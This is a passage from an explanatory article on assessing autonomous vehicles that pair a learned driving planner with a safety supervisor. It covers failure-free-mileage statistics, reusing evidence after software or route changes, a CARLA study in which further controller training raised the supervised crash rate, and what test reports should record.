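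For a planner that uses camera images, the outcome also depends on how the simulated vehicles look. In *RECAST* (2026), the same planner avoided collisions 22.2 per cent of the time with one method of drawing the other vehicles and 63.0 per cent with another. Engineers who replay an intervention could run the replay with several plausible models and report the range of outcomes.

### What 10,000 kilometres can show

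To show that the failure rate is below R, a tester must drive a distance of about 3/R without a failure. The same rule gives an upper bound on the rate after a failure-free drive of any length. If crashes occur independently at a constant rate, 10,000 kilometres without one give a 95 per cent upper bound of about 3 crashes per 10,000 kilometres, or one every 3,300 kilometres. With one crash in the same distance, the bound would be about 4.7 per 10,000 kilometres.

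The bound applies to the supervised car. To see what the drive shows about the planner and the supervisor separately, suppose the supervisor intervened 40 times (an invented figure) and replay can reliably identify which interventions prevented a crash.

| Interventions that prevented a crash | Planner's estimated crash rate alone | Upper bound on the supervisor's miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | One every 250 km | 7% |
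| 10 | One every 1,000 km | 26% |
| 0 | No crashes in this drive | No evidence |

The supervised car has the same clean record in every row, but the fewer real dangers the supervisor faced, the weaker the evidence that it is reliable. For example, a supervisor that misses 26 per cent of dangers on average still has about a 5 per cent chance of catching all of 10 dangers.

The assumption of independence is also doubtful. A car that drives the same 50-kilometre route 200 times covers 10,000 kilometres, but the later drives repeat many of the conditions of the earlier ones. According to *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (2022), after extensive testing without failures, a calculation that assumes independence can give the most optimistic answer consistent with what an assessor believed before the tests.

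*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) compared classical and Bayesian methods for showing that an automated car has a low fatality rate, and found that all of them required a prohibitive number of miles.

### Old data after an update or on a new route

The crash rate may change whenever the software or driving conditions change. Suppose a planner crashes at one roundabout in 1,000 and nowhere else. A 10,000-kilometre test with 100 roundabouts has a 90 per cent chance of ending without a crash. On a new route with one roundabout per kilometre, the same planner would crash about 10 times in the same distance.

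A software update can introduce new faults while fixing old ones, so engineers need a reason to believe that the new version is at least as safe before they reuse the old version's data.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) calculates how much old data can contribute in such cases. In its example, a car has driven in a city in winter and will now drive there in summer with the same software. Difficult situations make up 14 per cent of winter scenarios and 9 per cent of summer ones, so the assessor is 90 per cent confident that summer driving is no more dangerous.

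The calculation uses the most pessimistic beliefs that fit the assessor's stated assumptions. With these numbers, 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure could replace only about 120 summer scenarios, and further winter data would add little. If the car had already completed 200 summer scenarios, the assessor would be 84 per cent confident that it fails in at most one scenario in 1,000, and the winter data would raise that confidence to 90 per cent.

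How much the old data still count depends on the assumptions, but they lose most of their value even though the new conditions are probably easier. Weather records can support the claim that summer is easier, but no evidence that simple can show that a retrained neural network is safer. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues leave software updates to later work.

### When a safer controller makes the vehicle less safe

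Developers could try to avoid retesting the whole vehicle after each update by measuring how often the new controller creates a hazard and multiplying this by the supervisor's miss rate from earlier tests. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) tested whether this calculation is valid.

Researchers trained a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saved five versions of it at successive stages, C1 to C5. The supervisor, which they call a safety monitor, stayed the same throughout. It used lidar, which the network did not, and braked if an object ahead was too close for the car's speed.

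Each controller drove 2,400 scenarios without the supervisor. These combined 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random variations. A run ended when the car crashed or reached its destination. The researchers then replayed the recorded runs with the supervisor and measured its coverage, the share of the controller's crashes that it prevented. The crash rate of the complete vehicle is

controller's crash rate × (1 − coverage).

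During the replay, the supervisor could brake only in the last two seconds before a recorded crash. If it could have braked earlier, a false alarm might have slowed the car enough that it never met the hazard. The table compares C2 with C5, the most heavily trained version.

| Traffic | Crashes per km without supervisor, C2 | C5 | Coverage, C2 | C5 | Crashes per km with supervisor, C2 | C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
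| Default | 0.50 | 0.29 | 76% | 57% | 0.120 | 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 | 0.32 | 73% | 54% | 0.130 | 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 | 0.51 | 75% | 60% | 0.173 | 0.204 |
| Twice both | 0.74 | 0.55 | 74% | 60% | 0.192 | 0.220 |

At every traffic level, C5 was safer than C2 by itself, but the car crashed more often under C5 with the supervisor. In the third row, C5 caused 26 per cent fewer crashes than C2 by itself but 18 per cent more with the supervisor. Using the coverage measured with C2 to estimate the supervised car's average crash rate with C5 would have given a figure 39 per cent too low.

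As a hypothetical example, suppose a controller creates a hazard in 1 per cent of situations and the supervisor misses 10 per cent of those hazards. The vehicle then crashes in 0.1 per cent of situations. After more training, the controller creates hazards in only 0.5 per cent of situations, but the supervisor misses 30 per cent of them, so the vehicle crashes in 0.15 per cent of situations.

In 10,000 situations, the old controller creates 100 hazards, and the supervisor misses 10 of them. The new controller creates 50, and the supervisor misses 15. If the training had removed only hazards that the supervisor could handle, the supervisor would still have missed 10, and the vehicle would have been as safe as before. The vehicle becomes less safe only if the new controller also creates more hazards that the supervisor misses.

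Hobbs and colleagues describe the advantage that engineers need not repeat the supervisor's check whenever they change the planner. A proof that covers every possible command remains valid for a new planner, provided that its assumptions hold. But a measured miss rate may not carry over, because a supervisor can miss hazards when its assumptions fail, for example when it does not detect an object in time, and the planner affects how often the car gets into such situations. Terrosi and colleagues conclude that developers need to test the complete system after every change to the learned component.

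The study shows that the effect is possible, but not that it is common. All five controllers came from one training process, and even C5 crashed about once every two to three kilometres without the supervisor. The difference in default traffic is so small that it could be due to chance. The set-up also prevented the supervisor from causing crashes, which a real one could do by braking needlessly. Training did not always make the supervised car less safe, since it crashed less often with C5 than with C1.

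### What a test report should record

A count of interventions alone has little value. California's Department of Motor Vehicles used to require companies to report every time a test car left autonomous mode, even for routine or precautionary reasons. The department dropped the requirement because the reports gave no "meaningful safety insights", according to its *Final Statement of Reasons*. Companies must instead report system failures in which a test driver takes over. They must also report collisions, hard braking, immobilised vehicles and miles travelled, according to the department's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*.

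To assess a planner and its supervisor, a test report needs more detail:

- **Interventions by cause.** The report should distinguish a dangerous trajectory from a late message, a sensor fault or another driver's cut-in, and state what replay predicts would have happened without each intervention.
- **Missed hazards.** These include dangerous commands that the supervisor allowed but that happened not to cause a crash. Engineers can look for them with a passive monitor whose rules do not depend on the supervisor's own verdict.
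- **False interventions.** These can endanger the traffic behind, and they also make the planner look worse than it is.
- **Exposure.** The total distance should be broken down by road type, speed, weather and traffic, with separate figures for the planner and the fallback.
- **Software versions.** Each result should name the versions of the planner, the perception software and the supervisor, so that nobody combines data from different systems by accident.
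- **The supervisor's assumptions.** The report should list the assumed braking rates, delays and sensor errors, and every occasion on which the real values fell outside them.

Missed hazards and false interventions should be counted separately, because a combined count can make a monitor look more trustworthy than the full data would justify. Salako and Muhammad calculated how many correct decisions a supervisor's monitor would need after one error to regain an assessor's confidence. In one case, the assessor believed that even a good monitor makes some errors, but could not rule out that it makes only one type. If the log included the error's type, the worst-case confidence fell to zero and no number of correct decisions could restore it. If the log recorded only "one failure", a finite number of correct decisions was enough to restore confidence.

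If a simulation can run the vehicle both with and without its supervisor, the results should also cover both cases. *Unifying Evaluation of Machine Learning Safety Monitors* (2022) proposes separate figures for the safety gained, the hazard that remains and the loss of availability, such as time spent stopped. The report should state whether each figure comes from recordings, simulation or the road, because the survey *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (2024) cites research in which tests on recorded data missed safety violations that appeared when the component drove in a simulator.
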